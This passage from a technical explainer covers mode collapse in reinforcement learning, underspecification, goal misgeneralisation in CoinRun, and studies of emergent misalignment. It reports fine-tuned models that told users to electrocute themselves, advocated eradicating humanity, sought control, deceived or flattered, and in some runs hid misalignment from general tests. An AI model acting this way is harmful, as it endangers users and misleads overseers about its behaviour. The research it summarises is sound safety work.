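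He demonstrates the effect with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of the 27. The reference model is correct about 35 per cent of the time. The trained model has to choose the third symbol from the second alone, so it can't look back at the first. He optimised the penalised objective by gradient ascent, starting from the reference model:

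| β | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The model's short memory explains why it abandons most of the correct sequences, but not why it ends up with only one. It could choose the first symbol at random and copy it twice, which would keep 000, 111 and 222. This policy is also fully correct, and if it produces the three sequences in the reference model's proportions, it has a smaller divergence than always writing 000. The single sequence isn't the best this model can do under the objective, so the last stage of the collapse must come from the search. In a further experiment that supports this, Dymetman removed the memory limit, which made the filtered model available, but gradient ascent still collapsed at small values of β. Starting from the solution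 for a moderate β largely prevented the collapse.

He proposes reversing the divergence. KL(q‖a) averages over the answers that the new policy gives. Forward KL instead averages over the answers that the filtered model gives, so it heavily penalises a policy that drops any of them. But this doesn't remove the conflict between variety and accuracy. In the three-symbol example, the short-memory policy with the lowest forward KL is correct only 39 per cent of the time.

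### Why the likelier answer gains

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Every mixture of correct answers then earns the same reward, and the training algorithm determines which mixture the model ends up with.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple case in which the policy has one adjustable number for each outcome and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. Training follows the slope of the expected reward in very small steps. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and its advantage Aᵢ is its reward minus the policy's current average reward, then

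rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

If outcomes i and j have the same reward, they have the same advantage A, and the right-hand side is A(pᵢ − pⱼ). As long as A is positive, the more likely outcome becomes even more likely relative to the other, because it appears more often and so training reinforces it more often. If the two probabilities are exactly equal, they stay equal.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the ratio between two outcomes grows exponentially, even when their rewards are equal. For tied correct answers, this can't continue. The advantage of a correct answer is 1 minus the accuracy, so it shrinks as the model improves. Write W for the probability of a wrong answer and suppose that only one wrong answer is possible. The same training rule then gives

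rate of change of W = −W² × (S + (1 − W)²)

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of the correct answers. Once the model is nearly always right and one correct answer dominates, the bracket is close to 2, so W is roughly 1/(2t) after training for time t. The log-ratio of the dominant answer to another correct answer then grows at a rate of about 1/(2t). The log-ratio itself grows like half the logarithm of t, and the ratio grows like the square root of t. Multiplying it by ten takes about a hundred times as much training. With many equally likely wrong answers, the ratio grows almost in proportion to t, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

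*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) supports this calculation. It proves that the gap between the policy's expected reward and the maximum is at most a constant divided by t, and explains how to adapt the proof to tied optima by adding up their probabilities. Since the log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities can't grow faster than W, this bound alone rules out exponential growth of the ratio in the long run.

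Solving the equations for Dymetman's five answers, starting from the reference model, shows how much variety is left at each level of accuracy:

| Accuracy | Answer 1, share of correct answers | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Training time (time to 90% = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0 |
| 90% | 11% | 57% | 32% | 1 |
| 99% | 4% | 79% | 17% | 7 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 94% | 5% | 54 |

The point at which training stops affects which of the equally rewarded policies the developer gets. A run that stops at 90 per cent accuracy produces a policy that still gives all three correct answers regularly. If training continues indefinitely, the policy collapses, as Sinha and colleagues say, because the ratio has no upper limit.

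The algorithm also affects which behaviour reinforcement learning settles on. The paper's abstract claims that collapse is independent of the optimisation algorithm and describes a different equation, in which the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward. Under that equation, tied outcomes would keep their original ratio, so the policy would not collapse onto one of them. Natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by how much it changes the probabilities, behaves this way in the same simple case. It maximises the same expected reward as ordinary gradient ascent, but it approaches the filtered model, while ordinary gradient ascent approaches a policy with one answer.

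In real training, chance also affects the outcome, because the algorithm learns from only a sample of answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In a group of eight, a correct answer with a probability of 1 per cent fails to appear 92 per cent of the time. It then gets no direct reinforcement, while more common correct answers become more likely.

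### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability to stop the likelier outcome from becoming even more likely. They call this inverse probability scaling. An outcome that appears half as often then gets twice the reward when it appears. In the simple case, training stops changing the probabilities when each one is proportional to the outcome's original reward. For the five answers, each correct answer ends up with a probability of one third and each wrong answer with zero, whatever probabilities the reference model gave them.

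The method gives probability to lower-reward outcomes as well as to those tied for best. If two outcomes have rewards of 1 and 0.5, their final probabilities are two thirds and one third, so the average reward is 0.83 instead of the possible 1. A developer who wants only the best outcome would have to give the second one a reward of zero.

Sinha and colleagues first tested it on a grid where the agent starts in one corner and can either increase one coordinate by 1 or stop and collect a reward. The two-dimensional version has four equally good regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, and so did FlowRL, a method meant to match the distribution of rewards. GRPO with inverse probability scaling covered all four. The distance from a distribution proportional to reward was:

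| Method | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| FlowRL | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 0.003 | 0.00037 |

The improvement is about ninefold in two dimensions but less than a third in four dimensions. The measure also favours the new method, because standard GRPO isn't designed to make probabilities proportional to reward.

In a second grid, two destinations had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly every time, even with a bonus for randomness. With inverse probability scaling, the policy reached the two about equally often. It still settled on a few paths to each, so the method preserves variety only among outcomes that the developer counts as different.

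The gains were larger for language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid solutions each. The table gives the share of valid solutions that each trained model found:

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean and DNA puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The method estimates each outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of samples. This suits these puzzles because a program can tell whether two solutions are the same. If the outcomes were long proofs and no two matched word for word, every proof in the group would get the same estimate and the scaling would change nothing. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes.

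### One attempt and many attempts

Most of the evidence on large language models comes from counting solved problems. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises work by Yue and colleagues (2025), which found that models trained with verifiable rewards can beat the original model on Pass@1 but lose to it on Pass@k when k is large.

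For example, suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B one time in 20. Its average Pass@1 is 27.5 per cent, but with 100 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both, so its Pass@100 is close to 100 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 100 per cent on A and lowers it to zero on B, Pass@1 rises to 50 per cent but Pass@100 falls to 50 per cent.

A fall in Pass@k isn't quite the same as collapse among tied answers, because a model that always gives the same correct answer to a problem has a perfect Pass@k on it. Pass@k falls only when the model becomes much less likely to find any correct answer to some problems. The ideal optimum with a KL penalty can't explain such a fall on the training problems, because it makes every correct answer more likely than before. The cause could be the search, limits on what the network can represent, or the way training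 on one problem changes behaviour on another.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed the change during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model, for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems, and tested it on two harder sets of problems:

| | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
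|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs barely raised the model's success rate with one attempt and lowered its success rate with 256 attempts by nearly five percentage points. Over the same epochs, its success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7 to 77.1 per cent.

Their explanation is that most of the training goes into problems the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't noticeably improve Pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy. The estimate is rough, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 per cent will sometimes be solved in one of eight attempts, even though its Pass@256 is only 92 per cent.

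Chen and colleagues found that the model learned to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times before training, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. The fall in Pass@256 therefore combines gains and losses, and doesn't support some researchers' conclusion that this kind of training gives models no new abilities. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, Pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult tests. There were no correct answers to reinforce, so this training could only make wrong ones less likely.

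A lost solution may also be easier to recover than Pass@k suggests. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes between a model that never starts on a valid approach and one that starts but then goes wrong. The study gives the model the opening of a particular approach and leaves it to do the rest. If the model can finish, a prompt could bring back an approach that it no longer chooses by itself. Training can also be designed to preserve such approaches. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that its method, tested on six mathematics benchmarks, makes models forget far fewer of the correct approaches they had before training.

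### Do KL penalties prevent collapse or cause it?

Researchers disagree about how the KL penalty affects variety. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use the penalty partly to avoid mode collapse. It makes the objective strongly concave, so there is only one best policy, which gives some probability to every answer that the reference model might give. They point out that the objective is concave in the policy's probabilities but not in the network's weights, so training may not find that policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the optimum itself is often collapsed, particularly when β is small and the correct answers have equal rewards.

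Both sides start from the same formula, and much of their disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.499 and another 0.001. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.998 and 0.002. The ratio is unchanged, so in one sense nothing has collapsed, but a user who asks 100 times will probably never see the second answer. A KL penalty preserves variety that the reference model already has, but it can't make an uneven spread even.

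The penalty offers much less protection when rewards aren't exactly tied. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a fixed penalty can't prevent concentration on one strategy if its advantage in expected reward over the next best is large enough compared with β. Such a gap can easily arise even when every answer earns 0 or 1. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by algebra with 90 per cent success and by geometry with 80 per cent, and can't improve either rate. A correct answer earns 1 by either method, but the strategies have expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. With β at 0.01, the optimum multiplies the odds of choosing algebra by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

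Huang and colleagues also report sudden falls in accuracy late in training for five methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty and with a symmetric penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They attribute the falls to the model losing distinct strategies, some of which it needs for problems that its most common strategy can't solve.

Changing the type of divergence has had mixed results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blame the standard KL penalty for lower Pass@k and propose other divergences, and Dymetman cites their work as evidence that these improve both Pass@1 and Pass@k. But one of the late falls that Huang and colleagues observed occurred in a run that used one of these alternatives. In their paper on KL penalties and mode collapse, GX-Chen and colleagues found that neither forward nor standard KL is enough by itself. They change the objective so that its optimum covers all the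 high-reward answers, and this works with either divergence.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, distinguish collapse in the optimum from collapse during the search. They gave a policy 100 actions, of which two separate groups of 25 earned the reward. GRPO kept both groups at every positive β they tried. They also tested self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is shown a correct answer and scores the model's own attempts token by token. An attempt that resembles the example scores higher than an equally correct one that doesn't, and most examples are of the most common kind. Self-distillation collapsed onto one group at every β because its optimum favours some correct answers over others.

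They also trained a small language model to find paths through graphs where some routes to the target were shorter than others. On larger graphs of the same kind, self-distillation had the best success rate on a single attempt. But when they removed an edge from the routes to one of the two target nodes, which left fewer valid paths, the self-distilled model had learned only the easy routes and failed completely.

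## Do models that fit their training equally well behave alike in new situations?

Training scores a model on a limited range of situations, so two models with equal scores may act differently elsewhere. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found their self-distilled model's weakness only when they removed an edge from the graphs. Other pairs of models differ only in their parameters and act identically everywhere.

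### Different parameters, same behaviour

A hidden unit in a neural network combines its inputs into one number and passes it on. A very small network with one input, x, and two hidden units might compute

output = 2 × max(0, x − 1) + 5 × max(0, 3 − x)

Swapping the two units only reorders the sum. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, all with the same outputs and therefore the same training loss. Rescaling gives infinitely many more solutions with the same loss. For example, doubling the parameters leading into a unit and halving the one leading out leaves the output unchanged, because 2 × max(0, x − 1) equals 1 × max(0, 2x − 2).

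Changes like these are called parameter symmetries. The resulting networks behave identically, so a designer can ignore the choice between them. But rescaled copies may begin to behave differently if training continues, because the slope that gradient descent follows is different for each copy.

### Different rules, same training data

Now suppose the delivery robot learns from examples when to cross a road. Every example shows either a green pedestrian light and stationary cars, where the right answer is to cross, or a red light and moving cars, where the right answer is to wait. At least four rules fit all the examples:

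| Rule: cross if | Green, cars stopped | Red, cars moving | Green, ambulance coming | Red, road empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the light is green | Cross | Wait | Cross | Wait |
| no vehicle is moving | Cross | Wait | Wait | Cross |
| both are true | Cross | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| either is true | Cross | Wait | Cross | Cross |

All four rules have a training loss of zero. A million more examples of the same two kinds wouldn't separate them, and neither would a validation set from the same streets. But one example of an ambulance at a green light, labelled "wait", would rule out two of them. This ambiguity does no harm until the robot encounters an ambulance or an empty road.

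In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many good models can reach similar error rates on the same problem, as *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) recounts. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of the same events. Breiman's models differed in which variables were important.

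Ganesh and colleagues turn the idea into two definitions. Two models belong to the same Rashomon set if they differ by no more than a chosen margin on every measure that the developer uses to judge them. Two models in the same set show multiplicity if they differ by more than a chosen margin on some other measure, such as fairness or accuracy on a new kind of data. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units are in the same Rashomon set but show no multiplicity in their behaviour. The four crossing rules do show multiplicity when the other measure is how they handle ambulances.

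### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines how often this happens in practice. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. When these models behave differently on other data, the procedure cannot pick out the ones that behave as the developer wants.

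Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic from its early days. The model has two parameters, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so each infected person causes β new infections a day, while a fraction 1/D of the infected recover. Infections therefore grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early data reveal only this difference. The peak, however, depends on the product βD, the number of people whom one infected person infects in a susceptible population. Three pairs of values with the same early growth give very different peaks:

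| β, per day | D, in days | Early growth rate, per day | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 15% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model by gradient descent, the resulting forecasts matched the early data identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the starting value of D. An epidemiologist would choose between the forecasts using outside evidence, such as data on how long patients stay infectious.

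A second example uses real genetic data. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts a medical trait can use any one of them with little effect on its accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different combination of variants, one from each such group. All the models did about equally well on British participants, who also supplied the training data. On other participants their accuracy varied far more, and their ranking on the British test barely predicted their ranking there. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

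Large neural networks can differ in this way even when the developer makes no deliberate changes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with a different random seed for each. The seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the initial parameters. The copies classified 75.9 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, give or take 0.11 percentage points, but their accuracy on other kinds of images varied substantially. The researchers found evidence of underspecification in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

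D'Amour and colleagues distinguish defects that improve a model's score on the training objective from defects that leave the score unchanged. One classifier of skin lesions, for example, relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict cancer in the training images, so a model that ignored it would have made more errors on them. D'Amour and colleagues would expect identically trained models to share this defect. When a defect doesn't affect the score, retrained copies may differ in whether they have it.

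Retraining with new random seeds is a useful test of whether several solutions fit the training equally well, but it can miss such ties. If the retrained copies behave differently in new situations, the data and objective did not fully determine that behaviour. If they all fail in the same way, either the objective favours a solution that fails there, or several solutions are tied and the training method keeps selecting the same one.

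### A coin at the end of the level

In the best-known experiment on this problem, the agents failed in the same way across random seeds, even though the reward didn't favour the behaviour that led to the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that headed for the coin would earn the same reward as one that just headed right.

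The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but gets a low reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of ability, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach states that an incompetent one would not.

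An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. But a baseline agent, which the study used to estimate how often a player would get the coin by accident, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at staying alive.

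Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55.5 per cent of those levels, it misses the coin in only about 0.9 per cent of all training levels. A difference of less than 1 per cent of the reward was therefore enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found them in any part of it.

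Breaking a tie between policies doesn't always lead training to the best one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, finding the cheese earned more reward than going to the corner, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

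They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. The reward had never distinguished between the two, so whether this was a mistake depends on which one the designer intended.

### Identical behaviour, different internals

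The CoinRun agents might have differed from a coin-seeking agent during training in small ways that a closer look would have revealed. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, ruled out such differences in a simpler setting. They trained 100 neural networks to imitate an optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks learned from the same examples and differed only in their random seeds. A program called a model checker then calculated every state each policy could reach and the probability of every move between states, which gave an exact comparison instead of an estimate from sample trips.

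Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Gross and colleagues then ranked the inputs to each network by how much a small change in each would affect its output. Some of the 82 were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's horizontal position, and others the reverse. The researchers chose five policies with different rankings and gave the taxi more jobs. The table shows each policy's probability of completing them all:

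| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

With nine or ten jobs, all five policies failed. Policy 2 was the best, but nobody could have learned this from watching the taxi complete five jobs any number of times. When the five policies voted on each action, the taxi always completed seven jobs, so voting was better than picking one policy at random.

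Gross and colleagues attribute the divergence to the internal differences. But they don't report the same test for policies with matching rankings, which might also have diverged. The experiment shows that identical behaviour on one task doesn't guarantee identical behaviour on a longer one, but it doesn't show that this kind of ranking can predict which policies will diverge.

### Bad medical advice

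Language models are the most closely studied case. Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small dataset of programming requests and answers that contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it with many datasets, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it after reinforcement learning too.

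Training on bad medical advice has the same effect. A model could fit this advice by giving harmful answers only to medical questions, or by giving them to all questions. Both rules fit the dataset equally well because every example in it is medical.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured both behaviours. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 5,400 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. Another model judged the results on 24 general questions and 30 medical ones that they had kept out of training. The table gives the share of answers that were coherent but harmful:

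| Training | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| The same, with 5% selected harmless data | 1.48% | 52.35% |

Without countermeasures, the model gave harmful answers to about a fifth of the general questions. A model fine-tuned on good answers from the same source gave no harmful ones, so medical training alone didn't cause them.

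The KL penalty, which holds a model close to the reference model, nearly eliminated the general harm, but it also made the model worse at the narrow task of giving harmful medical advice. The share of medical answers that were both coherent and harmful fell from 51.73 to 35.77 per cent. Among coherent answers alone, the harmful share fell further, from about 76 to 37 per cent, because the unpenalised model gave incoherent answers to 32 per cent of the medical questions and the penalised one to less than 4 per cent. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the medical examples themselves, so it opposed the change those examples were meant to produce.

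The last row of the table is closer to a purely narrow solution. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in a few harmless examples on other subjects, about 270 if they made up 5 per cent of the training set. They chose examples to which the original model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did, and left out refusals. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful medical advice as often as before but rarely gave harmful answers to general questions. As in CoinRun, a few examples from outside the usual range had a large effect. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, but the method worked similarly on three other datasets.

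A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training on medical examples produces the general one. Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also used a KL penalty, and obtained models that were misaligned in medicine but not in general. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's team found that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the model's parameters than narrow misalignment, as measured by the norm (the overall length of the change). The general solution was also more stable. The narrowly misaligned models became generally misaligned after very little further training without the penalty.

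The general solution behaved worse but also had a lower training loss, so the two solutions were not exactly tied. The training data contained no examples of harm outside medicine, and the rules "harmful in medicine" and "harmful everywhere" make the same predictions on every training example. But a network only approximates a rule, and in these experiments it approximated the general one more closely.

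The return of general misalignment is consistent with this. At an exact optimum of the training loss, the slope is zero, so gradient descent would have stayed there apart from random fluctuations. The narrow model was a good solution only for the objective with the penalty, and once the researchers removed the penalty, the slope of the loss led away from that model. This doesn't by itself explain why training led to general misalignment instead of a better narrow solution, but the differences in size and stability help explain it. The norm is a measure to use with some caution, because rescaling a hidden unit can change the norm without changing what the network does.

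A low rate of harmful answers to general questions also doesn't prove that the model has learned the narrow rule. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models on each of three sets of bad advice, mixed half and half with ordinary conversations, and found significant emergent misalignment in only one of the six resulting models, at 18 per cent. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work in which diluting the harmful data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests, while the models still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the training data. A rule such as "be harmful when the question looks like the harmful examples" fits a mixed dataset well, and 24 general questions might not reveal it.

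### How surprising and how robust is emergent misalignment?

Several papers from 2026 dispute what these experiments show. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, which weakens as questions become less like the training data. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the harmful training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for "evilness".

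The farther a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations come from the layer with the strongest result, so a layer chosen in advance might give a weaker one, although the pattern appeared in many layers. Distance also only ranks prompts and doesn't predict how misaligned the model will be overall. Even so, the result suggests that "narrow" and "general" are two ends of a scale. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may be very likely to give bad advice about diet, less likely to give bad advice about money, and unlikely to write malicious code.

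Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples in a different format while keeping their content. For instance, they turned a question about exercise and blood donation into a request for a computer function that decides who may donate. Training on code produced less emergent misalignment than training on advice, by an average of 52.5 per cent. The test questions ask for advice or opinions, so a model trained on code has to generalise further.

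Soligo and colleagues had found that models misaligned by different datasets share a common internal direction, a pattern of activity that researchers can add or remove to make a model more or less misaligned. Li and colleagues confirmed that the directions for medical and financial advice are similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. There may therefore be several general solutions, and the format of the data affects which one a model learns.

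*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) raises a different doubt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 examples of good advice, and then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Length has nothing to do with harm, yet when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their results don't show that it is an illusion, though they used only one base model and mainly one subject.

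Some training examples also contribute more to misalignment than others. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and got a misalignment rate of about 45 per cent. They then estimated each example's influence on that rate, removed a fifth of the data and trained again, with 12 runs for each comparison. Removing examples at random made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. All the examples were harmful, and a classifier's ratings of their harmfulness predicted these changes less well than the influence estimates did. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer can't predict the outcome from the dataset alone. Part of the difference may come from how thoroughly the model learned to give bad career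 advice, since training on only the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of such advice, from about 95 to just under 80 per cent.

Comparing results between studies is even harder. Most studies follow Betley and colleagues in both the number of questions, a few dozen or fewer, and the scoring rule. An answer counts as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or when researchers move the thresholds. The figures for medical and career advice are therefore best compared within each study.

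To measure the effect more carefully, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each dataset, they excluded test items on the same subject. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, which showed almost no misalignment. They trained each model on each dataset only once, but the breadth of the experiment makes it unlikely that emergent misalignment is a product of a few odd questions.

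They also found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong, so a developer who compares fine-tuned models by that rate would judge them about equal. Wang and colleagues had noticed a similar contrast between models trained on insecure code, which tended to seek control and violate privacy, and models trained on incorrect advice, which tended to recommend harmful things directly.

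## Can anyone predict which solution training will select?

Researchers found the differences between these fine-tuned models by testing them after training. For some much simpler models, they can predict the result of training with a few lines of algebra.

Suppose the delivery robot predicts its delay at a crossing from the number of people waiting there. Two cameras count the people, and the predicted delay in seconds is w₁ times the first count plus w₂ times the second. In the training data the cameras always agree and each person adds two seconds, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit perfectly, including (1, 1) and (2, 0). If three people are waiting and the second camera fails and reports zero, (1, 1) predicts 3 seconds and (2, 0) predicts the correct 6. If the first camera fails instead, (1, 1) still predicts 3 and (2, 0) predicts 0.

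The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so gradient descent always changes both by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ stays constant. From (0, 0) the difference is 0, so training ends at (1, 1). From (1, −1) the difference is 2, so training ends at (2, 0). In both cases gradient descent finds the solution nearest its starting point. When it starts from the origin, that is the solution with the smallest norm. According to Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, the same is true of every least-squares problem with too little data to determine the weights.

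Changing the algorithm also changes the result. A method that adjusts one weight at a time, starting with the first, goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The scale of the inputs matters too. If the first camera reports three times the true count, gradient descent from the origin learns weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and the first camera then supplies 90 per cent of the prediction. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach some equally good solutions rather than others its implicit bias, because the loss does not specify it.

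### When the starting point stops mattering

Soudry and colleagues solved a second case, in which a classifier chooses between two answers by the sign of a weighted sum. They assume that some weights classify every training example correctly. The usual loss then keeps falling as those weights grow, so, like 1/x, it has no minimum. Only the ratio of the weights affects the answers, and they prove that during training this ratio approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary between the two answers to the nearest training example. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary account for nearly all of the remaining loss, so they determine the direction in which training moves the weights.

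The result holds from any starting point, but the approach is very slow. Take a single training example whose two features have the values 2 and 1, with the loss e^−(2w₁ + w₂). The largest margin requires w₁ to be twice w₂. If training starts at (−1, 2) and takes very small steps, it goes as follows:

| Training time | Loss | Weights | w₁ divided by w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | (2.4, 3.7) | 0.65 |
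| 1 million | 0.0000002 | (5.2, 5.1) | 1.02 |
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | (10.7, 7.8) | 1.36 |

A developer who looked only at the loss would have stopped long before the ratio came near 2. For almost every dataset, the distance from the final direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the training time, so halving the distance requires squaring t.

The theorem is also specific to gradient descent. On the same example, a method that always adjusts the single most useful weight would change only w₁. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, also has a different bias. To predict the solution, we need to know the data, the loss, the algorithm, and when the algorithm will stop.

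### Small, flat or common solutions

Large networks are much harder to analyse. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a guide to open problems for mathematicians, has a section on which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data. Researchers have several overlapping hypotheses.

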